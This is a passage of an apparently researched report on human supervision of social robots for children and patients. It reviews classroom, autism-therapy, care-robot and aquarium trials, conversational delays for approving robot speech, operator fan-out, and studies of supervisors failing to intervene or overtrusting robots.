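The teacher who vetoed SPARC's proposals in two English primary schools was part of a larger experiment. Senft and colleagues tested 75 children in three groups of 25, with each child playing the food-web game with the robot. In the first group, the robot was passive, so it read out the instructions, followed the child's face and swayed slightly, but gave no help during the game. In the second, it proposed help under the teacher's supervision. In the third, it ran autonomously, using what it had learned from the teacher during the 25 supervised sessions.

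The children played four rounds and took a test before the first, after the second and after the fourth. In each test they drew lines connecting animals to their food. There were 25 correct lines and 95 incorrect ones, so a child who guessed would still get some right. The score subtracts the number expected from guessing:

*P* = (correct lines − all lines drawn × 25/120) / (25 − 25 × 25/120)

A child who draws five correct lines and three incorrect ones scores about 0.17, and a perfect answer scores 1. The learning gain is the share of the missing knowledge that the child picked up between the first test and the last:

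*g* = (*P* at the end − *P* at the start) / (1 − *P* at the start)

Going from 0.20 to 0.30 is therefore a gain of 0.125, or an eighth of what the child still had to learn.

| Measure | Passive robot | Supervised robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learning gain | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Different correct feedings found per round | Baseline | More (512) | More (246) |
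| How long each round lasted | Baseline | Longer (118) | Perhaps longer (2.9) |

The numbers in brackets are Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. Senft and colleagues count values above 3 as strong evidence of a difference, values below a third as evidence of no difference, and values in between as inconclusive. A round ended when three animals ran out of energy, so a longer round means the child was playing better. The evidence on round length is the weaker of the two game results because a test across all three groups was inconclusive.

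An active robot clearly got children to try more of the right foods, but having the teacher there to check it made no detectable difference. When Senft and colleagues compared the two active robots, the Bayes factor was 0.15 for correct feedings and 0.29 for the length of the rounds, both favouring no difference. For the test scores, the published intervals suggest that any true advantage for the supervised robot is unlikely to be more than about 0.04, or a third of what the children typically gained.

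The children with active robots found more correct pairs but did no better on the test, which is a little odd. Each child played for only seven or eight minutes, which may be too short for any kind of help to affect test results. A child who feeds wheat to a mouse because the robot has just slid the two together may also not remember the pair afterwards.

### What the autonomous robot owed to its teacher

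The autonomous robot in this experiment had learned everything it did from the supervisor, a teacher, so the results don't show that she was unnecessary. The experiment compared her live decisions with behavior learned from her earlier ones. The robot used only actions she had demonstrated, and for each type of action it waited about as long after a feeding as she had, although it used most types at different rates than she did.

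That result is still useful for a school, because it suggests that once a good teacher has spent 25 sessions with a robot in a narrow task, she may be able to stop checking each action without any measurable loss to the pupils. The finding can't be extended to a robot that no teacher has trained. Senft and colleagues also had no group to test whether the learned behaviour was better than hand-written rules or even random actions, and they acknowledge that either might have done no worse.

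The teacher's supervision also varied from session to session. In the first sessions she mostly operated the robot by hand, and after the second she wrote that she "found it difficult to know how best to respond". In the sixth she let few suggestions through because she wanted to slow the game down. By the thirteenth she had noticed that the robot "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". If she was right, some children in the supervised group missed help that the autonomous robot would have given. Supervision can therefore lower the quality of a session as well as raise it, and an average over 25 children would hide both effects.

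Her diary also doesn't quite match the log. From the twelfth session on, she described letting the robot carry out many of its suggestions, but the number she accepted did not rise over the 25 sessions. Her sense of how much she relied on the robot seems to have changed more than her behaviour did. Studies that only ask supervisors how much they intervene could get inaccurate answers for the same reason.

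She was the only teacher. She had practised with two children beforehand, did not know what the researchers expected to find, and later became one of the paper's authors. A teacher with twenty years' experience might have added more, or might have found the tablet a nuisance.

Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about vulnerable children. Pupils with special educational needs played with the robot, but Senft and colleagues excluded their data, even though a veto is supposed to matter most for these children. For ethical reasons, the teacher and a second adult also stayed in the room, out of the child's sight, for every session, including those with the autonomous robot. The experiment therefore compared checking every action with having adults nearby, which is a smaller difference than the terms "supervised" and "autonomous" suggest.

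The researchers also did not measure distress, the harm that advocates of the veto mostly want to prevent. The children probably felt little of it, since the robot used prewritten phrases and the game was about animals. A group of 25 would also have been far too small to detect rare harm. If none of the 25 children with the autonomous robot had become upset, the true rate could still have been as high as one child in nine.

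### The DREAM trials

The project that developed SPARC also ran two randomised trials with autistic children. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, December 2025) describes both. The therapy targeted the social skills that children practise in DREAM's games.

The first trial had 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years. Those in the robot group had 12 sessions in a clinic. They had results equivalent to conventional treatment and were significantly more engaged. The second trial had 63 children with an average age of 5.9 years and replaced the clinical equipment with a simpler set-up suited to schools and homes. After five sessions, the results were again equivalent to standard treatment.

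These are among the better trials in the field. In *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, Han, Weng and Xu (2026) review AI-based interventions for autism and judge that certain robot-assisted therapies have the strongest evidence from randomised trials, while many of the other interventions rest on small samples and short follow-up. Equivalence with ordinary therapy is encouraging for a clinic deciding whether to offer robot-assisted therapy at all.

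Equivalent results do not show whether supervision helped, because both trials compared a supervised robot with human therapy. The results could have been equivalent whether a therapist corrected a robot that would have done badly alone or the robot would have done just as well with nobody checking it. Telling these cases apart would have required a third group of children who had the same robot and games but no one approving the robot's actions.

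The higher engagement in the first trial doesn't show that supervision helped either. Children may have paid more attention because a small robot is more fun than a worksheet, and that would be true whoever was controlling the robot.

It is also unclear what kind of control the children experienced. DREAM's engineers designed the robot for supervised autonomy, but an earlier phase of the project used a hidden operator. The abstract of David and colleagues' paper describes the two trials as different implementations of robot-assisted therapy and does not specify who controlled the robot in either. At least on that description, it would be a mistake to cite these trials as evidence that the veto worked.

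Nobody added the third group, perhaps because an ethics board would hesitate to let researchers leave four-year-olds with a robot that no one is checking, particularly when its designers have written that full autonomy is undesirable for such children. But a therapist could sit in the room in both robot groups, approving each action in one and having only a stop button in the other. Every child would have an adult at hand, and the comparison would still show whether checking each action helps.

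### Teaching beside a robot

The most striking number in favour of human involvement comes from a meta-analysis that Wang and co-authors published in the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* in 2025. (They are not the team that reviewed robots built on language models.) Behaviorist Book Club's *The Effects of Robots on Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* reproduces the abstract. The meta-analysis combined 58 results from 14 small studies, with 408 autistic children in total, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.829 (95% interval 0.657 to 1.000).

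The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.829 would move a child from the middle of the comparison group to about that group's 80th percentile, which is a lot for any therapy. The effect was smaller when teachers were less involved and larger when sessions were longer.

This is weaker evidence for supervision than it first appears, because an involved teacher does much more than supervise. She might explain the game, point to the toy, praise the child and practise the same skill again after the robot has stopped. All of that is teaching, and children probably learn more when they get more of it. A supervisor who only vets the robot's sentences does none of this, and if she vets them well, the child may not notice that she has done anything.

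The difference is clearer in a second meta-analysis, of robots that teach cognitive skills such as vocabulary and mathematics (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026, *Social robots*). In studies that compared a robot with a human teacher, the effect was large when the robot taught together with a human (*d* = 0.88), but there was no benefit when it replaced the teacher (*d* = −0.06).

Since both figures use human teaching as the baseline, it is tempting to subtract one from the other and conclude that adding a teacher to a robot is worth about 0.94. That is a reasonable guess about the value of a second teacher. As an estimate of the value of oversight it has several problems:

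- The teachers who worked with a robot were there to teach, and their pupils got a robot on top of ordinary lessons.
- The two figures come from different studies, with different pupils, robots and tests.
- de Winter and colleagues included Wizard of Oz studies, so a robot that "replaced" the teacher may have had a person controlling it.
- They left out studies of autistic people, people with learning disabilities and people with dementia.

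The second of these problems applies to the autism meta-analysis too. Nobody assigned the 14 studies to have more or less teacher involvement. Studies with more involvement may also have had longer sessions, more experienced staff or children with milder difficulties. Longer sessions were associated with larger effects in the same data, so if those studies also tended to have longer sessions, teacher involvement would look helpful even if it did nothing. Effects also varied with the robot's role, the skill measured, the region, the design of the experiment and whether there was a control group. Fourteen studies are too few to separate that many influences. Each supplied about four results, but many of those presumably describe the same children.

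The dependence on control groups is also worrying because young children improve over a few months even without an intervention. In a study without a control group, this improvement can look like an effect of the robot, so the headline figure of 0.829 may be too high.

A better approach is to vary the adult's presence within one study. *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2022) did this with 16 autistic children, who interacted with a social robot over several sessions with their parents either present or absent. The parents' presence did not necessarily affect how the children did. The sample is too small to settle much, and a parent in the room is not a trained therapist and has no veto over the robot's actions. Still, the study comes closer to isolating the effect of an extra adult than the large meta-analyses do, and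 it gives no reason to think that an adult's presence alone improves results.

### Care robots and the staff who run the sessions

Results for older people and hospital patients are less encouraging. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, from people with dementia to children having an injection. The average favoured the robots on all seven kinds of result they examined, including depression, agitation, quality of life and social skills. However, only the reduction in neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions in people with dementia, was statistically significant. That effect was 0.44 on a scale similar to *d*. It was based on six studies, and removing any one of five of them made it non-significant.

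Their estimate for autistic children's social and communication skills was 0.45, from five randomised trials with 151 children. The 95% interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the robots might have helped a great deal or done harm. This is a reason for caution about the other review's estimate of 0.829, which was reported with much more certainty. The two reviews measured somewhat different things, but stricter requirements for the studies and a more cautious statistical method seem to have removed most of that certainty.

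Kim and Jeon's review offers limited evidence on supervision. They noted whether each trial had a facilitator, a member of staff who runs or supports the session, and what that person did. But they tested only whether results depended on the type of robot, the group of patients and the length of the programme. They did not set out to record the robot's level of autonomy. They also excluded telepresence robots controlled by clinicians, so the arrangement with the most human control is missing from any comparison.

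They do report that, in the minority of trials that covered it, patients generally accepted the robot better when a dedicated facilitator supported the session. The largest effects also tended to come from places with a regular routine and consistent support, while the two trials in homes or the community had smaller and less consistent effects. Two trials are very few, and homes differ from hospitals in many ways besides the presence of staff.

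Kim and Jeon conclude that care robots are best used with a facilitator, as an addition to human care. This is sensible advice for a care home, since nearly all the evidence comes from facilitated sessions and there is little reason to trust a robot in untested conditions. But their conclusion doesn't show that facilitators improve results.

Facilitators' work also varies a lot with the robot. Eleven of the trials used PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch and does not speak, so a nurse who puts it in a resident's lap and stays to chat has no robot speech to block. If the resident becomes calmer, the change may be due to the seal, the nurse's company or both, and hardly at all to oversight of the robot.

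### What test scores leave out

Therapists who control robots describe benefits that a test about food webs would not measure. In research led by Saad Elbeleidy and presented in Mott's thesis, nine people who had used remotely operated robots with children described their work. Six were therapists, one was an educator and two ran robot programmes without a therapy qualification.

The therapists put the child's emotional safety before any exercise. One said that she constantly reads the child to build rapport, because nothing else she tries will work if the child isn't comfortable. Much of the information they use is not available to a robot. They wanted to know whether a child had eaten, had just fought with a brother or, as a colleague might mention in passing, had moved to a new foster home that week. A therapist who knows about the foster home can keep the robot from asking the child to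 talk about family. A trial would record no benefit from this, because the session would look like any other in the data.

They also improvised when the technology fell short. One had a button ready for when the battery ran low that made the robot say it was sleepy and needed a quick nap before its eyes went dark. Another had the robot say "let me think about that" while she typed an answer. Critics of hidden operators dislike such minor deceptions, but they kept the robot from suddenly shutting off without explanation or seeming to ignore the child's question.

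Human control also had drawbacks for the child. Therapists said the robot made sessions more work to plan and gave them one more thing to keep track of. One said he missed a chance to teach something while he fumbled with the controls. Another found it easier to adapt an activity to a child without the robot, because then she was doing the talking herself. Therapists give the child less attention while they are using the tablet, which may be one reason why supervision doesn't produce better scores even when the supervisor makes good decisions.

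Some of the benefits they described come from the robot itself, regardless of who controls it. One therapist spoke of a "perceived power shift", because a child finds a small robot less intimidating than a large adult who watches every move. An autonomous robot could presumably have the same effect.

Mott argues that designers should accept low autonomy as a permanent feature of robots for children, whereas others see it as a stopgap until the software improves. The interviews support the view that experienced users value control and use it with skill. They are weaker evidence that children benefit. Everyone interviewed had adopted the robots, and Peerbots, the non-profit that makes one of the control systems, helped recruit the interviewees, so people who tried a robot and gave up are probably missing. These users also chose or typed the robot's words themselves. A therapist who only approves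 what software proposes might notice less, because she is no longer composing the conversation.

If emotional safety matters as much as these therapists believe, children who feel safe should end fewer sessions early, and more of them should want to come back. A trial of supervision could easily record both.

### Where a supervisor has helped, and where nobody has looked

The station operator improved results a great deal and SPARC's teacher did not, most likely because the operator could do more that the robot couldn't. The station robot misheard most of what visitors said, and the operator could understand them. The classroom robot didn't need to understand speech, because it got the state of the game directly from the touchscreen, and it had already learned from the teacher how to respond. If this explanation is right, the more a robot lacks, the more a supervisor helps. Supervision should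 then bring large benefits when a robot is new to a task or recognises speech poorly, and small ones when a trained robot works in a narrow game. The explanation fits both experiments, but two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

The robots that people now most want to supervise compose their own sentences with a language model, but none of the trials described here compared such a robot with and without someone checking its sentences. A robot of this kind has far fewer obvious gaps than the station robot, so an operator may have less to add on an ordinary day, but its mistakes are also harder to predict.

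None of the trials in this report tested whether having a person approve a robot's actions helps people with dementia or children with severe autism. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025) found 20 studies of robots that support thinking and speech, only one of which used a randomised controlled design. Zhaisanbek and colleagues also criticise earlier reviews for paying too little attention to what therapists and caregivers do.

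The biggest gap in the evidence is whether supervision reduces harm, and ordinary trials are unlikely to be large enough to fill it. Suppose a robot says something harmful in 2% of sessions and a supervisor cuts that to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 sessions with the supervisor and another 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DREAM's first trial would have had 828 sessions in total if all 69 children had worked with the robot 12 times each.

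Researchers could learn more, sooner, from the sentences that supervisors block. The software can store every proposal along with what was happening at the time. Independent therapists who don't know what the supervisor decided could then judge each proposal and estimate how many would have upset the child, without any child having to hear them. The therapists would also need to look at the harmless sentences that the supervisor cancelled and the pauses while she decided, because SPARC's teacher blocked a good deal of help that the children could have used.

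## Whether one person can keep up with conversation, and with several robots

The pauses while SPARC's teacher decided did little harm, because the children could keep playing the touchscreen game. In a conversation, the person talking to the robot would have had to wait for an answer.

### How long people wait for an answer

People answer each other quickly. Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages (*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, 2009). The average gap was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest at 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers the slowest at 469. A newer comparison of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds between turns.

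Nobody can think of a reply in that time. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that preparing a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so people must start planning their answers while the other person is still talking. A supervisor can likewise start thinking about what the robot should say before the person finishes. But she can't check the robot's sentence until the software has written it, and the software usually waits for the person to finish.

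A long gap can also suggest an answer. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies, and that listeners start to expect such a reply after about 600 milliseconds. In one telephone call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard two seconds of silence and answered "Probably not" himself. A child who asks a robot "Did I do well?" may likewise take the silence to mean no while the therapist is still reading.

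People seem to allow robots a little longer to respond. Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009) found in *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?* that users preferred a one-second delay, and recommended that a robot react within two seconds.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025) tested longer delays in virtual reality. Each participant talked with nine characters run by a language model, which answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the characters seem slower and lowered other ratings, and participants found delays beyond four seconds harder to tolerate. The shortest delay was the average time the software needed to produce a reply, so adding three seconds for approval would bring it to 4.5 seconds, past the four-second point.

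### What three seconds of approval costs

Suppose a robot says 60 sentences in an eight-minute session, and a therapist takes three seconds to approve each one. The approvals add three minutes, so the session lasts 11 minutes. If the clinic keeps to eight minutes, only about 44 of the 60 sentences fit.

Three seconds is a plausible figure. In the published minute of SPARC's log, the teacher took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to answer each proposal, and just over two seconds on average.

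Passive approval does not necessarily save this time. If the robot waits three seconds for a veto, every sentence comes three seconds late, including those the therapist could have approved at a glance. A button that releases a sentence early would help, but then she would be pressing something for every sentence again. Shiwa and colleagues recommend a delay of at most two seconds. Even if the software took no time, a two-second countdown would have run out before SPARC's teacher answered three of the eight proposals.

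### Reading sentences that nobody has seen before

SPARC's teacher judged prepared actions, so she soon knew what "congratulate" would make the robot say. When a language model writes the robot's lines, the supervisor has to read each one to the end, because a single word can matter. "Will you show your brother?", a friendly question for most children, would be cruel to a child whose brother has just died. Adults read roughly four words a second, so they can read about a dozen words in three seconds.

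*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes an animated character that talks with psychotherapy clients under a clinician's supervision. The character appears on a phone screen, but a robot could use the same speech software. The team tested it on transcripts of real therapy sessions. With GPT-5.2, the language model they chose, its replies averaged 84 words, compared with 30 for the human therapists. A supervisor would need about 21 seconds to read an 84-word reply.

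She could not read the replies in advance. The model takes 5.2 seconds on average to write a whole reply, but the system passes the text to the speech software piece by piece, so the character starts talking almost immediately. This keeps the conversation natural, but the client hears the beginning of each reply before there is a finished version for anyone to approve.

Clinicians supervise Mind Companion in other ways. While the character is replying, separate software checks what the client has just said for facts, emotions, psychological patterns and signs of danger. This takes about 1.9 seconds, and the results influence the next reply, not the current one. Clinicians can read the results later. If the software detects suicidal thoughts or intent to self-harm, it ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers and blocks further conversation until a clinician has reviewed the case. If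 it detects delusions or mania, it gives a fixed warning but lets the client continue.

All these checks apply to what the client says. Kamber and colleagues describe no check on what the character says, and they did not test the safety monitoring.

Eleven mental health professionals, who did not know which replies came from software, rated GPT-5.2's replies 5.3 out of 7 on average and the human therapists' 3.5. These averages are weak evidence that such a system hardly needs a veto, because a veto is for the worst replies, which are hard to judge from an average. The raters also saw single replies on a page, and Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies may have scored better partly because of their length.

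### Ways to save time

A robot can fill the silence while the supervisor reads. In the virtual-reality study, some characters touched their chin or turned their head and said a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see..." while participants waited. Participants felt that these characters responded faster, especially when the delay was long, whereas a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. The supervisor can still veto a reply when the robot uses fillers, but the fillers become repetitive. Maslych and colleagues used six phrases, so a child in a session with 60 replies would hear each one about ten times. Fillers also can't plausibly cover a 21-second wait.

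The supervisor could approve topics or plans and leave the wording to the software. For example, she might let the robot ask about the weekend but not about school. She can decide this while the child is still talking about something else, which gives her perhaps half a minute to think without delaying the robot's reply. Giving up control over individual sentences may be acceptable for a child who finds a few subjects painful. It works less well for one who takes any correction badly, because the robot could correct him on any topic.

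Automatic filters can check each reply before the robot says it. A filter as slow as Mind Companion's analysis would take nearly all of the two seconds that people will comfortably wait for a reply, and the robot would have to hold back at least a full sentence for the filter to check. A filter doesn't get tired, but it may lack context, such as information about the child's brother. If it stopped one in 20 harmless replies, a 60-reply session would have about three needless interruptions.

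With long replies, a supervisor can also let the robot start speaking and cut it off if necessary. This can work because people read faster than robots talk. Suppose the robot speaks 2.5 words a second, and the supervisor starts reading the same reply on a screen at the same moment, at four words a second. She reaches the twentieth word three seconds before the robot says it, so she could stop a hurtful ending. But she reaches the fifth word only three-quarters of a second ahead, which is too late to judge it and press a button, so a hurtful opening would get through. A robot that breaks off in mid-sentence may also be upsetting in itself.

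Shorter replies would probably help more than any of these. If the software kept each reply to a dozen words, the supervisor could read it in about three seconds. The robot would be less expressive, but a dozen words is plenty for most six-year-olds.

### How many robots the formula allows

A remote operator who steps in only when needed might look after several robots. Engineers estimate how many robots one operator can handle at once, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich derive it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, mainly for robots that drive around and search for things.

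Let *N* be the time a robot can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *I* the time each intervention takes. In every cycle of *N* + *I* seconds, the robot needs the operator for *I* seconds, so it takes up this share of her time:

*I* / (*N* + *I*)

The number of such shares that fit into all of her time is

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1.

If a robot can run alone for 90 seconds and each intervention takes 30, the fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4. The operator spends 30 seconds on each of the four robots and gets back to the first just as its 90 seconds run out. With 80% automation, the same formula gives 80/20 + 1 = 5 customers per operator, which is the number Kawahara and colleagues expect.

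The intervention time tends to grow as the operator takes on more robots. It includes choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened, deciding what to do and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think finding out what has happened is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If following four robots lengthens each intervention from 30 seconds to 45, the formula gives a fan-out of 90/45 + 1 = 3, so four robots are too many.

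The formula overestimates how many children a therapist could supervise if she had to approve every sentence. Sixty replies in eight minutes is one every eight seconds. If each approval takes her three seconds, the fan-out is 8/3 + 1, or about 3.7, which implies that she could check every sentence for three children at once. But she would be switching between children every few seconds, and three seconds would no longer be enough to recall which of them can't bear being corrected.

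In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models in experiments and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can manage. Their model separates how long a robot can run alone from how long the operator thinks it can. If a robot could run for 90 seconds but a nervous operator checks it after 30, the fan-out falls from 90/30 + 1 = 4 to 30/30 + 1 = 2. An operator who has heard a robot say something awful to a patient is likely to check often, even if the software has improved since.

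### When two robots need help at once

A fan-out of four depends on the robots taking turns needing help. In the example, each robot needs the operator for 30 seconds in every 120, or a quarter of the time. If the robots need help independently, the chance that at least one of the other three needs it while she is busy is 1 − 0.75³, about 58%.

The next table also shows how long a robot would wait on average, based on a standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer. In the model, the times vary randomly around averages of 90 and 30 seconds.

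| Robots per operator | Chance that another robot needs help while she is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 seconds |
| 2 | 25% | 7.5 seconds |
| 3 | 44% | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 58% | 31 seconds |
| 5 | 68% | 49 seconds |

A 31-second wait only delays a search robot, but a person who waits that long for an answer will probably decide that the robot has broken down and leave. Even with two robots, the average wait is well above the four seconds that people in the virtual-reality study would tolerate. One operator can therefore share her time between conversations only if the robots can keep people occupied while they wait, or if something prevents the robots from all needing her at once.

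### Experiments with several social robots

In *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2008), one operator ran up to four robots that were all talking with people. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), the four robots also moved around.

In *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2012) explain how they kept robots from needing the operator at the same time. The operator controls one robot at a time while monitoring the others in the background, and software spaces out when they need her. For example, a robot might talk a little longer before asking a question whose answer she will have to interpret. The researchers found the system effective in simulations and a laboratory experiment. Spacing out the requests makes the fan-out formula more realistic,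 but it requires the robot to predict when it will need help, which is easier in a scripted conversation than in one where the customer can say anything and a language model replies.

Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011), members of the same group, also changed how they judged success. In *How many social robots can one operator control?*, they proposed customer satisfaction as an important measure of how well an operator and her robots perform, and used it in a simulation to estimate the team's performance before deploying robots in a shopping mall. Customer satisfaction suits social robots better than a count of active robots, because a robot can be active while talking nonsense to a customer.

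The most detailed results come from an aquarium in Osaka. *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-day trial with two booths near the exit, each with two small tabletop robots. The robots asked visitors what they had liked and then recommended a souvenir. On some days software made the recommendation, and on others an operator covering both booths did. The analysis covers 391 visitors.

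The second robot in each booth gave the operator time to catch up. When she asked to take over, one robot told the other what the visitor liked, such as white tigers, and asked for a suitable present. This sounded like chat to the visitor but served as a summary for the operator. She then spoke through one robot, using a voice changer so that it sounded the same as before. If she ran out of things to say, she could press a button to make the other robot ask a question such as "How much is it?"

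An average conversation lasted 359 seconds and occupied the operator for 81 of them, including the time she spent waiting to speak. The formula gives a fan-out of 278/81 + 1, or about 4.4, so she should have been able to handle two booths easily. The busiest hour had 17 conversations, which would have taken only 23 minutes of her time. Yet when both booths were in use and she had finished with one visitor, she reached the other in time in only 148 of 194 cases, or 76%. Some failures were due to technical problems such as an unstable network, and in others she couldn't start the next recommendation soon enough. When she didn't reach a visitor in time, the robots made the recommendation themselves.

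Visitors whom the operator served reported a stronger desire to buy the souvenir and were more willing to recommend the robots to a friend. Their ratings of satisfaction, the robots' understanding and the naturalness of the presentation were not detectably different. Sakai and colleagues think the fun of talking to a robot and getting a souvenir photo mattered more to satisfaction than who made the recommendation. They asked visitors about their desire to buy but give no sales figures.

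These results probably overstate how well the shared operator did. On her days, 80 of the 366 completed conversations went ahead without her, and the researchers switched a conversation to the software when she had trouble managing it. The comparison therefore seems to cover only the reactions of visitors she reached.

The shortest time between finishing with one visitor and asking to take over the next was nine seconds. Sakai and colleagues suggest that this is too little time to understand what the next visitor has said, and they want software to summarize it. They did not measure how tired the operators became or report how many recommendations were unsuitable.

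Reaching three-quarters of the visitors is good enough for an operator selling souvenirs, because the software still gives the others a reasonable suggestion, but a therapist who intervened in only three-quarters of the moments when a robot was about to upset a child would be failing. Where a bad sentence could do real harm, a clinic should plan on one supervisor for each robot until someone shows that one person can keep up with several.

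## Whether supervisors notice errors and act on them

A supervisor with only one robot and enough time to read can still let a bad sentence through. In the earlier example, a boy covered his ears when a door slammed, and the robot was about to tell him, "No, that's not right, try again." A therapist checking that sentence could go wrong in four ways.

| Failure | What the therapist does | What the log shows |
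|---|---|---|
| Missing the error | Doesn't read the sentence, or sees nothing wrong with it | Approved |
| Deferring | Thinks it sounds harsh but assumes the software has a reason | Approved |
| Hesitating | Knows it is wrong but is reluctant to interrupt, and the moment passes | Approved |
| Rejecting out of habit | Cancels it, as she would have cancelled anything | Rejected |

The log looks the same whether the therapist missed the error, deferred or hesitated, but the remedies differ. A clearer screen might help a therapist who missed the error, but not one who saw it and hesitated. Habitually rejecting suggestions happens to protect this boy, but it does harm when the suggestions are valid. SPARC's teacher noticed that she had been skipping valid ones.

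### Operators who would not interrupt

Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, encountered hesitation while extending the listening software from Kawahara's group. Users talked about a holiday or another recent event to an animated character on a screen, not a robot, which encouraged them with short replies such as "That's great!" or a simple question. A remote operator watched and listened, and could press a microphone button to speak through the character.

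In pilot sessions, Kawai and colleagues told operators to take over whenever they felt that the user had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did so, even when long silences made the problem obvious. The operators were listening, so they almost certainly noticed the silences. The researchers suggest that the job was unfamiliar, that social norms discouraged interrupting, and that some operators could not judge when to step in. Users rated the supervised system no better than the software alone.

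The team then had the software prompt the operator to take over and display the reason. Any of four things triggered a prompt:

- The user had been silent for more than four seconds.
- Two of the user's turns in a row were shorter than 20 phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.
- Three of the character's replies in a row were stock phrases such as "I see".
- None of the character's last four replies had expressed a feeling or asked a follow-up question.

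University students in three groups of 20 each spent eight minutes talking to the software alone, the software with a prompted operator, or a human operator throughout. The prompted version scored significantly higher than the software alone for empathy and interest. Its averages for naturalness, satisfaction and timing were also higher, but not significantly. Full human control scored highest on all five measures.

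The prompted operator achieved this with a median of 4.5 takeovers per session, speaking for 18.5 seconds on average, about 4% of the session. Four students had no takeovers. Twelve of the other 16 agreed that the takeovers had improved the conversation, and three disagreed. The operator seemed mainly to help students who would otherwise have had a poor conversation, since the highest ratings were similar with and without an operator. Sessions with more takeovers got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because conversations that set off many prompts were already going badly.

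The experiment shows that a prompted operator can improve on this software, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Kawai and colleagues did not directly compare prompted and unprompted operators. One operator, who knew the aim of the study, handled every prompted session and could act only after a prompt. The students in that group also knew that a person was listening, which may have made the conversation feel more empathetic. In addition, a prompt both points out a problem and gives the operator permission to interrupt, and the reluctant operators in the pilots may have needed that permission.

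### People who follow a robot that is wrong

Robot researchers have paid more attention to deferring, which they often call overtrust. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead 42 volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

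All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. The other volunteers took part in follow-up tests where the robot's faults were more obvious, and some still followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 volunteers left by the marked exit. Following the robot to a back exit was not clearly foolish, because a building's emergency robot might have information about the fire that visitors lacked. Heading for a blocked room is harder to justify, but far fewer people faced that choice.

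Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether people would let a robot into a secure building. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories, where a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. Only three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in.

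In interviews afterwards, eight individuals and seven groups told Booth and colleagues that the robot might have been a bomb, and 13 of these 15 had opened the door for it. They may have deferred to the robot despite seeing the danger, though some may not have thought of a bomb until a researcher asked about their concerns. The results for groups suggest that a clinic may not make one person more careful by putting a second in the room.

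Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated by late 2026. In a newer study, *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot telling someone to take medication at four o'clock, when the person remembered five. Asked what they would do in that person's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 the remembered one. Some followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or thought someone had changed its settings. When the robot explained where its information came from, people were more likely to suspect that someone had altered the record, but their choices did not change significantly. Nobody in the video established which time was correct, and a stored schedule may well be more reliable than memory, so the study shows that most participants preferred the robot's answer, not that they were wrong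 to follow it.

To measure deference to a robot properly, researchers need to record what people think before they hear its opinion. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, using a simulated drone-strike task with 135 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of images labeled as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label on one of them. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again. The robot, whose opinions were random, had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

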